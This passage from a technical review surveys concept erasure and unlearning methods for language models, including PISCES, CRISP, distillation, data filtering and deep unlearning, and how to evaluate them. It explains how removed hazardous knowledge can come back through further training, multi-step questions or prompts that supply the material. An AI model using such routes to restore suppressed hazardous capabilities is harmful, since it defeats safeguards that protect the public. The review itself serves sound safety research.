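The XOR example meets this last assumption because U can be a, which is independent of the label ab, and multiplying a by the label gives b. AND does not meet it because every value of U would have to be possible with either label. Both classes would then need the same number of activations, but one class has one and the other has three.

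Simai and colleagues simulated what happens when the assumption fails. They made the label depend to varying degrees on one of three hidden numbers. A neural-network probe on the code stayed near chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost fully readable, while information about the third faded gradually as its dependence on the label grew. Most of it survived when the correlation was at most 0.5. (The correlation is between the hidden number and a continuous score, which the researchers divided into four labels.)

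For AND, the correlation between the label and one ingredient is √(p/(1 + p)), where p is the frequency of each ingredient. This is 0.58 when p is 0.5 and 0.30 when p is 0.1. If the simulation's results generalize, erasing a rare conjunction should remove little information about its ingredients on average.

On the biographies, the method preserved more information about profession than Obliviator at similar levels of gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

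| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing the majority gender is right about 54 per cent of the time, so gender was only partly erased in the Llama comparison. Simai and colleagues also tested LEOPARD, KRaM, FaRM, INLP and kSAL, a kernel method, on the BERT activations. Each left considerably more information about gender or lost substantially more about profession.

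### Why passing a probe test does not establish independence

A probe that finds information proves it is present, but a probe can miss information that another type would find. Akbari and colleagues saw this while testing a simplified version of Obliviator with a single large network. Neural-network probes on its output did no better than chance at predicting gender, yet a support vector machine was about 80 per cent accurate. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and trained the neural networks again, these did about as well as the support vector machine, so the first networks had failed to learn to use information that was present.

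The reverse happened in early tests of INLP on word vectors, where a neural network recovered gender and a support vector machine did not. Using several kinds of probe and counting the best score, as Akbari and colleagues do, is therefore a better test than using one. Conclusions can still differ between tests. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator erases gender fully, but in the *MANCE* experiments, which used other models and data, it did not reduce gender prediction to chance in any of the 13 models.

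MANCE++ had an easier test because the probes it trains against and the probe that produces the final score are all neural networks with the same type of architecture. A support vector machine might find information that these networks miss. The paper describes the results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not guarantees.

A low HSIC does not show independence either. Simai and colleagues prove that an activation's HSIC with another variable approaches zero as the activation is scaled toward zero. This scaling removes no information, because it is reversible. Obliviator rescales its activations to prevent this problem. But HSIC guarantees independence only when it is exactly zero for the whole population, which a finite sample cannot establish.

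Akbari and colleagues suggest a stricter test of whether a flexible probe can fit its own training data. If the classes still occupied separate regions, a large network could usually memorise which region belonged to which class. After Obliviator, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell nearly to chance. This is good evidence that the classes overlap, although a more flexible probe might still separate them.

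### Use on conjunctive hazardous knowledge

None of these studies tried to erase hazardous knowledge from a language model and then measured what the model could still answer. The erasure experiments used stored activations or embeddings, with labels such as gender, dialect, religion, sycophancy and facial attributes. Even *MANCE*, which covers 13 language models, does not report putting the edited activations back into a model to see what the model writes.

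The closest test with generated text is by Simai and colleagues, who used their decoder to make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. They decoded each activation h twice, once with the label "non-toxic" and once with "toxic", and added the difference to h. This lowered the toxicity score of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074, with a small loss of fluency. Tripling the adjustment lowered the score to 0.018, but perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 6.86. The test shows that a nonlinear edit can work during generation, but this edit steers the model from one value of a concept to another. It does not erase anything, because the original activation remains part of the sum.

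Getting enough labeled examples is another obstacle. The language-model tests in *MANCE* used 7,200 training examples per setting. If a hazardous combination occurs in 1 text in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain about seven cases, too few to compare distributions in thousands of dimensions. For each piece of knowledge to be erased, a developer would have to collect many more texts with the combination, and others with each of its features alone.

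Neither linear nor nonlinear erasers can prevent someone from recovering a conjunction if both of its ingredients remain readable, because anyone who can read both can combine them. The tests with gender and profession do not show this conflict, because profession only correlates with gender and does not completely determine it, as the ingredients of a conjunction do. An eraser can therefore remove one and keep most of the other.

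An eraser could still remove a rare conjunction by disrupting only the inputs that contain it. This would hardly change accuracy on each ingredient of the conjunction, but the edit might miss a prompt that introduced the ingredients in an unfamiliar way.

Frequently refitting a linear eraser during training led a small network to store the concept as a product with other features. Refitting a nonlinear eraser could push a network towards codes that are even harder to detect, but nobody appears to have tested this.

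The methods also differ in how they would fit into a finished model. LEOPARD is a projection, so a developer could merge it into the next layer's weights. MANCE++ must search stored original activations for neighbours each time it edits a new activation. Fitting MANCE++ took about eight minutes for one concept at one layer of a small model, compared with four seconds for LEACE. Because MANCE++ runs as a separate step, anyone who has the weights can skip it.

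## Removing knowledge through weights or training data

An eraser that edits activations doesn't change the weights that link "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball. A developer can change those weights, or keep the link out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Neither approach has to damage the model's representations of the two names, because the names don't imply the sport. Other combinations can be inferred from their parts. A model that stores who Anna's mother is, and who that woman's mother is, can infer who Anna's grandmother is even if it no longer stores that fact directly.

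### Editing what neurons write

PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edits the feed-forward part of each layer, also called the MLP. Its output is a sum,

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …,

where aᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds to the input and vᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron then adds to the activation. PISCES edits the vectors in four steps:

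1. Split each vector into features with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learned from the layer's outputs, but these are sums of the vectors, so it can split the vectors too.
2. Find the features that represent the concept by calculating which tokens each feature makes more or less likely, then check the selection by hand.
3. Choose the vectors in which one of these features is strong.
4. Set the features to negative values in those vectors, and write the rebuilt vectors back into the model.

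PISCES edits the model's weights, so nobody can switch the edit off as they could with a sparse-autoencoder edit applied at run time. It leaves most vectors unchanged because the autoencoder reconstructs each one with a small error, and these errors add up.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, and asked 50 open questions about each. They also asked about neighbouring topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. To test relearning, they took text about the concept, removed any passage that answered a test question, and trained the edited models on the rest. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's. MEMIT rewrites individual facts in the weights.

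| Model | Edit | Erased concept | Neighbouring topics | MMLU | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

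On Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally well before relearning, which restored 63 per cent of the lost accuracy after PISCES and 93 per cent after RMU. On Gemma, relearning restored 43 per cent after PISCES and 74 per cent after RMU. PISCES therefore removes more of the knowledge than RMU does, but much of it survives. Some of it may be in the attention heads, which PISCES does not edit.

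PISCES can erase only concepts that the autoencoder has captured. It worked best for concepts that the features matched closely, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which they did not match closely. A rare combination of common features is unlikely to have a clean feature of its own.

To erase Michael Jordan's sport, PISCES would remove the basketball feature from every neuron that writes it. This would leave both names intact but also erase the sport of every other basketball player. A narrower edit would change only the neurons that respond to the two names together. That would work if those neurons did nothing else, but if each one helps compute many conjunctions, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the edit would also damage other facts.

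### Training a model to suppress features

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects features automatically and uses training to find the change in the weights. It runs hazardous and harmless texts on related subjects through the model and counts how often each sparse-autoencoder feature is active in each set. It keeps the features with the largest difference in counts, then drops any whose total activation is not sufficiently greater on hazardous text than on harmless text.

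Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce three quantities at once: the strength of the selected features on hazardous text, the change in the model's activations on harmless text, and the change in its final activations on 20 harmless sentences about the hazardous field. Limiting this last change helps the model keep writing fluently about the field.

In the table, "related subjects" are school and college biology for the biology rows, and school and college computer science for the cybersecurity rows.

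| Model and WMDP subject | WMDP before | WMDP after RMU | WMDP after CRISP | Related subjects before | After RMU | After CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 68.3 | 34.5 | 30.9 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 55.3 | 27.8 | 29.7 | 55.3 | 48.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0 | 33.7 | 29.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9 | 28.7 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

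CRISP's main advantage over RMU is in biology, where CRISP kept nearly all of the related knowledge while RMU lost 6 to 9 points. Fluency on topics in the hazardous field still fell. In biology, Llama's fluency score dropped from 1.24 to 0.77 on a two-point scale with CRISP, and to 0.56 with RMU.

Ashuach and colleagues report no relearning test and call resistance to adversarial extraction an open question. As with RMU, the low scores alone don't show that the underlying facts are gone.

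CRISP's selection rule excludes two features that are each as common in harmless text as in hazardous text, even if they are hazardous only in combination. CRISP could then act on the combination only if a separate feature represented it. If one of the two features were more common in hazardous text, CRISP could select it, and training would then suppress it in hazardous text while trying to preserve it elsewhere. This resembles the eraser that disrupts only inputs containing the whole combination.

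### Copying a model into fresh weights

PISCES and CRISP both start from weights that contain the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why this is a problem even when the edited model behaves perfectly. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost exactly. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

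Networks with different weights can produce the same outputs. The bilingual model could match the English-only one by blocking its Korean just before the output, and a little training would undo the block. The third model learned only from the teacher's probabilities, which carried almost no information about Korean.

A developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used a conventionally unlearned model as the teacher. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. A student's resistance to relearning also depended on how well its teacher had been unlearned. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU left 6.8 per cent accuracy on the unwanted operations and 62 per cent on the others, while a method that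 pushes answers towards uniform guessing left 1.3 and 80 per cent. The student of the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the student of the other model.

Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper variant called UNDO damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN.

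UNDO's perturbed model is the unlearned model when α = 0 and a fresh network when α = β = 1. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning but requires more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

UNDO's results on WMDP were weaker. It slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. The team attribute the weaker results to a short repair phase, which used 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training.

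Distillation is no more selective than the teacher's outputs. If those outputs convey both ingredients but nothing about their combination, the student should learn only the ingredients. In the closest test, which used the AND-clause networks of Kodama and colleagues, distilled students seldom regained an erased clause when trained on the others. But those students had learned to match the original network on data without the erased clause, so the result doesn't show how much an unlearned teacher's outputs would reveal about that clause.

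### Filtering the training data

If a developer removes hazardous text before training, there is no hazardous knowledge to erase. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter first searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Over 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training.

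They also trained a model on data without any of the documents the first stage flagged. This removed 9.36 per cent of the documents in the last phase of training, compared with 4.96 per cent when the classifier was also used. The classifier therefore judged about half of the flagged documents harmless, and these probably contained much of the ordinary biology that a hazardous combination draws on.

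The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general test scores did not noticeably fall. When trained further on the hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text.

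Removing whole documents also removes any harmless material in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens with a classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token, so it can treat "virus" differently in a medical text and one about computers. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, tried to preserve knowledge of biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

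For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a blank marker had the same effect on medical text prediction as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000. Document filtering was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. Scores on medical exams fell to around chance, and performance on biology fell slightly. In a relearning test on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU-edited model to catch up with the unfiltered one.

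A linear probe distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. A model can therefore have a direction for a topic but very little knowledge of it. Neither finding nor deleting such a direction indicates whether the model has the knowledge.

In principle, filtering could remove an arbitrary combination while keeping its parts. For example, a developer could delete every passage that connects Michael Jordan with basketball and keep those about Michael Caine, Barbara Jordan and the sport itself. Neither experiment tested this, because both used classifiers that detect topics. A classifier for combinations would need examples of them, and would have to detect indirect statements, such as one that names Jordan's team.

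Filtering training data takes little compute, but applying the filter to an existing model means training it again from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, names the compute required as the main limitation of data filtering and safety training.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can lose a fact that can still be deduced from the facts it retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, which follows from the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. The paper calls a fact deeply unlearned only if it cannot be deduced from the retained facts using a given set of rules.

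The test used 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules for deducing some facts from others. Four unlearning methods were applied to four language models. The methods could remove a target fact with little damage, but when they had to make even a single fact impossible to deduce, they either failed or destroyed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. They worked better on the larger models.

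Deep unlearning only requires breaking each chain of deduction at one point, not removing every related fact. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) search a model for such chains, then find the set of facts that breaks them all and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. Suppose one chain uses facts A and B, another uses A and C, and the model's confidences in A, B and C are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Removing A alone would break both chains, but the method removes B and C because their confidences total only 0.7.

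In tests on family relationships in the Harry Potter novels, Wang and colleagues found that a target fact could still be reliably deduced after only that fact was removed. Also breaking the chains of facts that imply it prevented this, with less damage than removing every supporting fact. The result applies only to chains that the search finds. For hazardous knowledge, confidence is also a poor measure of what is lost by removing a fact, because a developer would care more about how many legitimate uses the fact has.

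The method works by removing at least one fact from each chain of deductions that leads to the hazardous conclusion. If every fact has to stay and the model can reason well enough to combine them, no edit to the stored facts can remove the conclusion. Models that write out their reasoning are better able to make such deductions. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning in these models as preventing them from reconstructing the removed knowledge in either their reasoning or their answer.

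Filtering has the same weakness. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris, without writing out any reasoning. It already knew about Paris, so it had to recognise a familiar place rather than discover a new fact. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that passed a filter. The *Deep Ignorance* models can't settle this, because the unfiltered model was weaker than other open models of its size, and the team stopped training it once it reached 50 per cent on WMDP biology.

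### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect unlearning cannot stop a model from using the removed knowledge. In their example, a tiger is a big, striped cat. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other concepts (a zebra is also big and striped), so a user can restore the concept by defining it in the prompt. The same would be true of a model that had never encountered tigers. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

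Their paper presents an argument without experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues found the effect in their filtered models. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held when the models were trained further and then questioned with the abstract in the prompt.

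This test measures reading more than reasoning, since each abstract contained the answer. A person who can supply the answer gains little from hearing it repeated, as does someone who has to define a tiger before asking about one. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use without a model. The argument is less reassuring when a model can find several scattered pieces of information and combine them for a user who wouldn't have known what to look for.

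A company that hosts its model can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied information. The company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

Removal can be worthwhile even if it only makes misuse harder. Retraining takes little computing power. The 10,000 steps of further training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Even the relatively harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce, and hazardous texts would probably be harder to obtain. They concede that nobody knows how much effort it would take to collect effective data. One group could also do the work and share the retrained model.

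The amount of training needed to teach a model the filtered knowledge probably depends on how much the filter removes. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed whole documents about the hazardous topic, including many of the component facts, so the models had a lot to learn. If a filter removed only the combinations of those facts, the model would already know the facts themselves and might need far fewer than 300 million tokens to learn how they fit together.

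## Measuring what an edited model can still do

The simplest test of an edited model is to ask it the questions it should no longer be able to answer, but a very small change to the model can be enough to produce a low score. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, then made them forget one class. When they changed only the final layer, accuracy on that class fell from 94 per cent to zero and accuracy on the other nine stayed at 93 per cent, even though the activations reaching that layer did not change.

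Evaluators can also probe the activations or train the model further. These tests detect cases like this one, but their results can be misleading in other ways.

### What a failed probe shows

Fel and colleagues order probing tests by how much the evaluator may change the original probe. The weakest test reuses a linear probe trained before the edit. In stronger tests, the evaluator retrains that probe, replaces it with a nonlinear one, or probes another layer.

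| Probe | What its failure shows | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from before the edit | The old direction no longer carries the concept | The concept along another direction |
| Linear, retrained after the edit | Linear probes gain nothing at this layer | Products of features and other nonlinear codes |
| Nonlinear, retrained after the edit | This type of probe finds nothing with this much data | Codes that another probe would find, and facts in later layers' weights |
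| Retrained at a later layer | The model has not rebuilt the concept there in a form this probe can read | Facts that other prompts or further training would bring out |

With only the first two probes, an evaluator would have missed the background that survived LEACE in Fel and colleagues' image model.

A probe's failure on the edited model is informative only if the same type of probe, trained on the same number of examples, succeeds on the unedited model. Otherwise the probe may have failed because it had too few training examples.

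Probes at later layers matter most for facts, because a later layer may retrieve a fact from its own weights. An evaluator therefore has to probe all the later layers, using several wordings of the prompt.

Fel and colleagues' last level uses a separate model to read the edited model's input or output. This can detect a hazardous answer, but it doesn't show whether the edited model's activations contain the concept.

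### Why a successful probe needs a control

Gao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of their classifiers' activations, using labelled images of every class, to find out whether the classifiers still carried information about the forgotten class. They did the same with a control, a network trained from scratch without images of the forgotten class. The table gives accuracy on that class. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

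| Network | CIFAR-10: own answers | CIFAR-10: linear probe | CIFAR-100: own answers | CIFAR-100: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Control, never saw the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| Unlearned with UNSIR and tied output weights | 12.9 | 31.2 | 21.0 | 35.2 |

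The control was never trained on the class and cannot name it, but the probe identifies it most of the time. The probe succeeds because the shapes and textures that the network uses to recognise other classes also distinguish this one, and the probe learns the label from its own training data. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network can do the task itself. Rathi and Radford's filtered language models similarly had little medical capability, although a linear probe could still pick out medical tokens.

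On CIFAR-10, the control scored 77 per cent and the original network 94, so only the 17-point difference can reflect training on the forgotten class. The network unlearned with random labels kept about nine tenths of that difference. On CIFAR-100, the control scored higher than the original, so probe accuracy there cannot show whether a network ever learned the class. Each class has only 100 test images, which may account for part of the control's lead.

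The last row shows Gao and colleagues' proposed method, which ties the output weights for each class to that class's average activation, so the final layer can't hide the class while the activations stay the same. They count a probe score below the control's as an advantage. But if the aim is a model that resembles one without the knowledge, a score this far below the control may mean the edit also damaged features the network needs for other purposes.

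A control is harder to obtain for a language model, because training one from scratch without the hazardous text is expensive. A cheaper option is to teach a model invented facts and then make it unlearn them, as in TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictitious authors. The control is then the model before it learned those facts. But facts added in brief training may be easier to remove than facts a model met throughout its original training. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, most edits for TOFU barely changed the internal measure the paper uses.

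### Equal answers before further training

A model can match a control on every question and still behave differently once training resumes. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove this for the prediction head, the final layer that turns an activation into scores. Suppose that one training step on example i changes only the head. The scores for another example j then change by

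−η · (φᵢ·φⱼ) · gᵢ,

where φᵢ and φⱼ are the two activations, η is the step size, and gᵢ measures how the loss on example i responds to its scores. Two models with equal scores have the same gᵢ. If the products φᵢ·φⱼ differ between them, the same step changes their answers by different amounts.

Suppose an edited model and a control both give two true statements a score of 0. In the control, the activations for the statements are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the edited model, they are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A training step that raises the first statement's score to 1 leaves the second at 0 in the control but raises it to 0.8 in the edited model. The edited model has recovered most of the second statement without training on it, even though the two models' answers were the same before the step.

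The proof covers only updates to the head, but experiments with image classifiers gave a similar result. Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes with eight unlearning methods, and compared the results with networks retrained from scratch on the other 80. They then froze the activations and trained a new head on the remaining classes and half of the forgotten images. In general, the more a network's features differed from those of the retrained networks, the more its accuracy on the forgotten classes differed from theirs, with some methods scoring higher and others lower.

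The same comparison revealed damage that standard tests had missed. The retrained networks reached 90.3 per cent accuracy with a new head trained to recognise flowers, while the unlearned ones ranged from 75.5 to 89.7 per cent. For one of the weaker methods, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Even a retrained control may differ from the original in more than the deleted knowledge. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which a network trained on all the data relies on a simple shortcut. A network trained without an arbitrarily small part of that data instead learns the XOR of two inputs, a feature the first network never had. An evaluator should therefore train several controls, if possible, to see how much they vary.

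### Matched questions

The framework in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* compares how an edit affects three sets of material: the hazardous subject, related material that the model should keep, and general material. For WMDP, the related questions come from the virology, college biology and computer security parts of MMLU, and the general questions come from the rest of MMLU. Related questions are useful only if they don't require the hazardous facts and the original model answers them well above chance.

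The framework also measures change inside the model. For each weight, it takes the slope of the model's loss on a set of texts and squares it, which shows how sensitive the loss is to that weight. The size of the change in these values after an edit determines one of four classes:

- *No-op*: the values change by less than 1.5 per cent on every set.
- *Globally destructive*: they change on general text at least three quarters as much as on the more affected of the other two sets.
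- *Partially localised*: they change more on hazardous text than on related text.
- *Collateral dominant*: they change at least as much on related text.

The paper tests 12 unlearning methods on four language models. The table gives results for seven of them on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 69.8 per cent on WMDP biology and 65.7 per cent on the general questions. Relearning consisted of brief further training on 50 documents from the hazardous collection.

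| Edit | Class | Biology after edit | Biology after relearning | Computer security after edit | General after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | No-op | 70.5 | 70.5 | 80 | 65.7 |
| RMU | Partially localised | 32.9 | 69.4 | 58 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | Collateral dominant | 26.9 | 68.7 | 32 | 61.4 |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 52.9 | 69.4 | 58 | 62.9 |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 64.1 | 69.8 | 70 | 64.1 |
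| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28 | 26.8 |
| LoKU with FILA | Globally destructive | 23.4 | 24.8 | 29 | 25.3 |

Among the edits that didn't ruin the model, Adaptive RMU and RMU lowered the score most before relearning and rebounded most after it. Every edit in the middle four rows ended within about a point of the original score, so each rebound was about as large as the earlier drop. This weakens the paper's finding that edits with a larger internal change on hazardous text tend to recover more, because an edit that had changed little had little to recover.

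The last two edits resisted relearning, but those models also answered general questions at about chance. An evaluator who skipped the general questions could mistake this collapse for successful removal. Collapse did not always prevent recovery. A Zephyr-7B model damaged by gradient ascent regained 17 points on average across biology and cybersecurity.

The internal measure cannot replace testing the model with questions. DPO changed the sensitivity values more on related text (17.8 per cent) than on hazardous text (7.6 per cent), but the edited model's accuracy fell less on related questions than on hazardous ones. Across the 12 methods, an edit's selectivity on the internal measure had almost no correlation with its selectivity in the model's answers.

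Results for one model may not hold for another. RMU had no useful effect on Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.5 per cent on WMDP biology before the edit and 83.0 per cent after it.

### Recovery above a control

The TRIAGE experiment used only one amount of further training and had no control model that lacked the knowledge. Comparing the edited model with such a control makes it possible to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning.

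Take these invented numbers. The original model scores 64 per cent, the edited model scores 27, and further training raises the edited model to 58. It has regained 31 of the 37 points it lost, or 84 per cent, but it may have learned some of the answers from the new data. The evaluator gives the same training to a control without the knowledge, which then scores 35 per cent. Recovery above the control is

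(58 − 35) / (64 − 35) = 79 per cent.

A value of 0 means that the edited model did no better than one that learned only from the new data, and 100 per cent means that it matched the original. In a stricter comparison, the original also gets the same training. If that raised the original's score to 66, recovery would be 23/31, or 74 per cent.

The 79 per cent result also needs an error margin. With 1,273 questions, the number in WMDP biology, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 12 percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 43 points. These figures assume that the three models' errors are independent. Because the models answer the same questions, the real margins are probably smaller.

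Testing models after only one amount of training can miss a large difference between edits. The next table, which also uses invented figures, compares two edited models and a control. The original model still scores 64 per cent.

| Training texts | Edit A | Edit B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| 10 | 56 | 30 | 27 |
| 100 | 58 | 58 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 63 | 61 |

The two edits look the same before training and after training on 100 texts. After 10 texts, recovery above the control is 78 per cent for edit A and 8 per cent for edit B, so someone with few texts would recover much more with edit A. At 10,000 texts, the control performs almost as well as the original, so the test no longer separates recovery from new learning.

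The evaluator should draw a second curve against computing power, because someone with only ten texts can still train on them many times. The curves show how much data and computing power someone needs to reach a given score, which is a better measure of the obstacle to misuse than a percentage. The area under a loss curve, as in prequential description length, can summarise the whole range, but very different curves may have the same area.

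Another way to separate recovery from new learning is to test the model on facts left out of the further training, as Deeb and Roger do. A control should gain little on these facts, and any gain probably comes from learning the format or guessing better. Dolgova and colleagues trained on half of the forgotten images but scored the networks on all of them, so their accuracy figures mix recovery with new learning. Their comparison with retrained networks partly corrects for this.

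If the training facts include both ingredients of a held-out combination, a capable model might work out the combination, and so might the control. The evaluator should therefore score such combinations separately from those whose ingredients do not appear in the training facts.

### Questions that take several steps

An edited model may fail a direct question about a fact and still use that fact to answer another question. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, tested this with questions such as where the chief executive of Tesla was born, which requires knowing who the chief executive is. They used NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn single facts while also training it on facts it should keep. Accuracy fell from 99.2 to 66.8 per cent on the forgotten facts, but only from 98.1 to 90.0 per cent on multi-step questions that depended on them. There was no control without the facts,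 so some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing or from other associations in the question.

Later benchmarks added more kinds of question. *GONE* (2026) includes questions that take two or three steps to answer. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests each fact with direct, reverse and indirect questions. For the fact that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, the reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle, and the indirect one mentions only a disaster in January 1986. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions brings it out.

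In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single-fact questions with six types of multi-step question. One type requires following a chain of facts. Another, conjunctive composition, asks what several subjects have in common. The table shows, for some of the results, the percentage of the original accuracy that each edit removed. PALU is a method that makes a model less certain about the first few words of its answer.

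| Model and edit | Single facts | Chains | Shared property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, PALU | 61.9 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

Single-fact scores can thus understate or overstate how much accuracy a model loses on shared-property questions. In the first row, the model kept 78 per cent of its accuracy on single facts. If a shared-property question involves two facts and the edit removes facts independently, the loss should be about 39 per cent when the model needs both facts and 5 per cent when either is enough. The actual loss was 88 per cent. For PALU on Qwen3-32B, the same calculation gives a loss between 38 and 85 per cent, but the actual loss was 13 per cent. The edits must therefore have affected something besides the separate facts, perhaps how the model handles a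 particular form of question.

Qian and colleagues also found that several ways of bringing back forgotten answers often worked better on multi-step questions than on single facts.

These results do not directly measure the erasure of conjunctive knowledge, because the ingredients of such knowledge determine the answer only in combination. In a shared-property question, any one of the subjects may be enough to suggest the answer.

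### Testing the ingredients and the combination

To test knowledge stored in a combination of features, an evaluator needs questions about each feature alone and about the combination. For example, if an edit targets the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, questions about Michael Caine and Barbara Jordan could test the two names separately. Questions about other basketball players would show whether the edit had also removed knowledge of the sport.

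The evaluator should match the answers for each combination instead of comparing averages. Suppose a model knows the first ingredient for half of the combinations and the second ingredient for half. It could know both ingredients for anywhere from none to half of the combinations, depending on how much the two halves overlap. The evaluator also needs the original model's scores, since that model may know both ingredients and still fail to combine them.

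If the edited model can still produce both parts but not their combination, the edit has done what the developer wanted, at least for that wording. The evaluator should then let the model reason in writing before it answers. This may let it recover a combination that follows from its parts, like the identity of Anna's grandmother, but should not help with one that doesn't, like a sport from two names.

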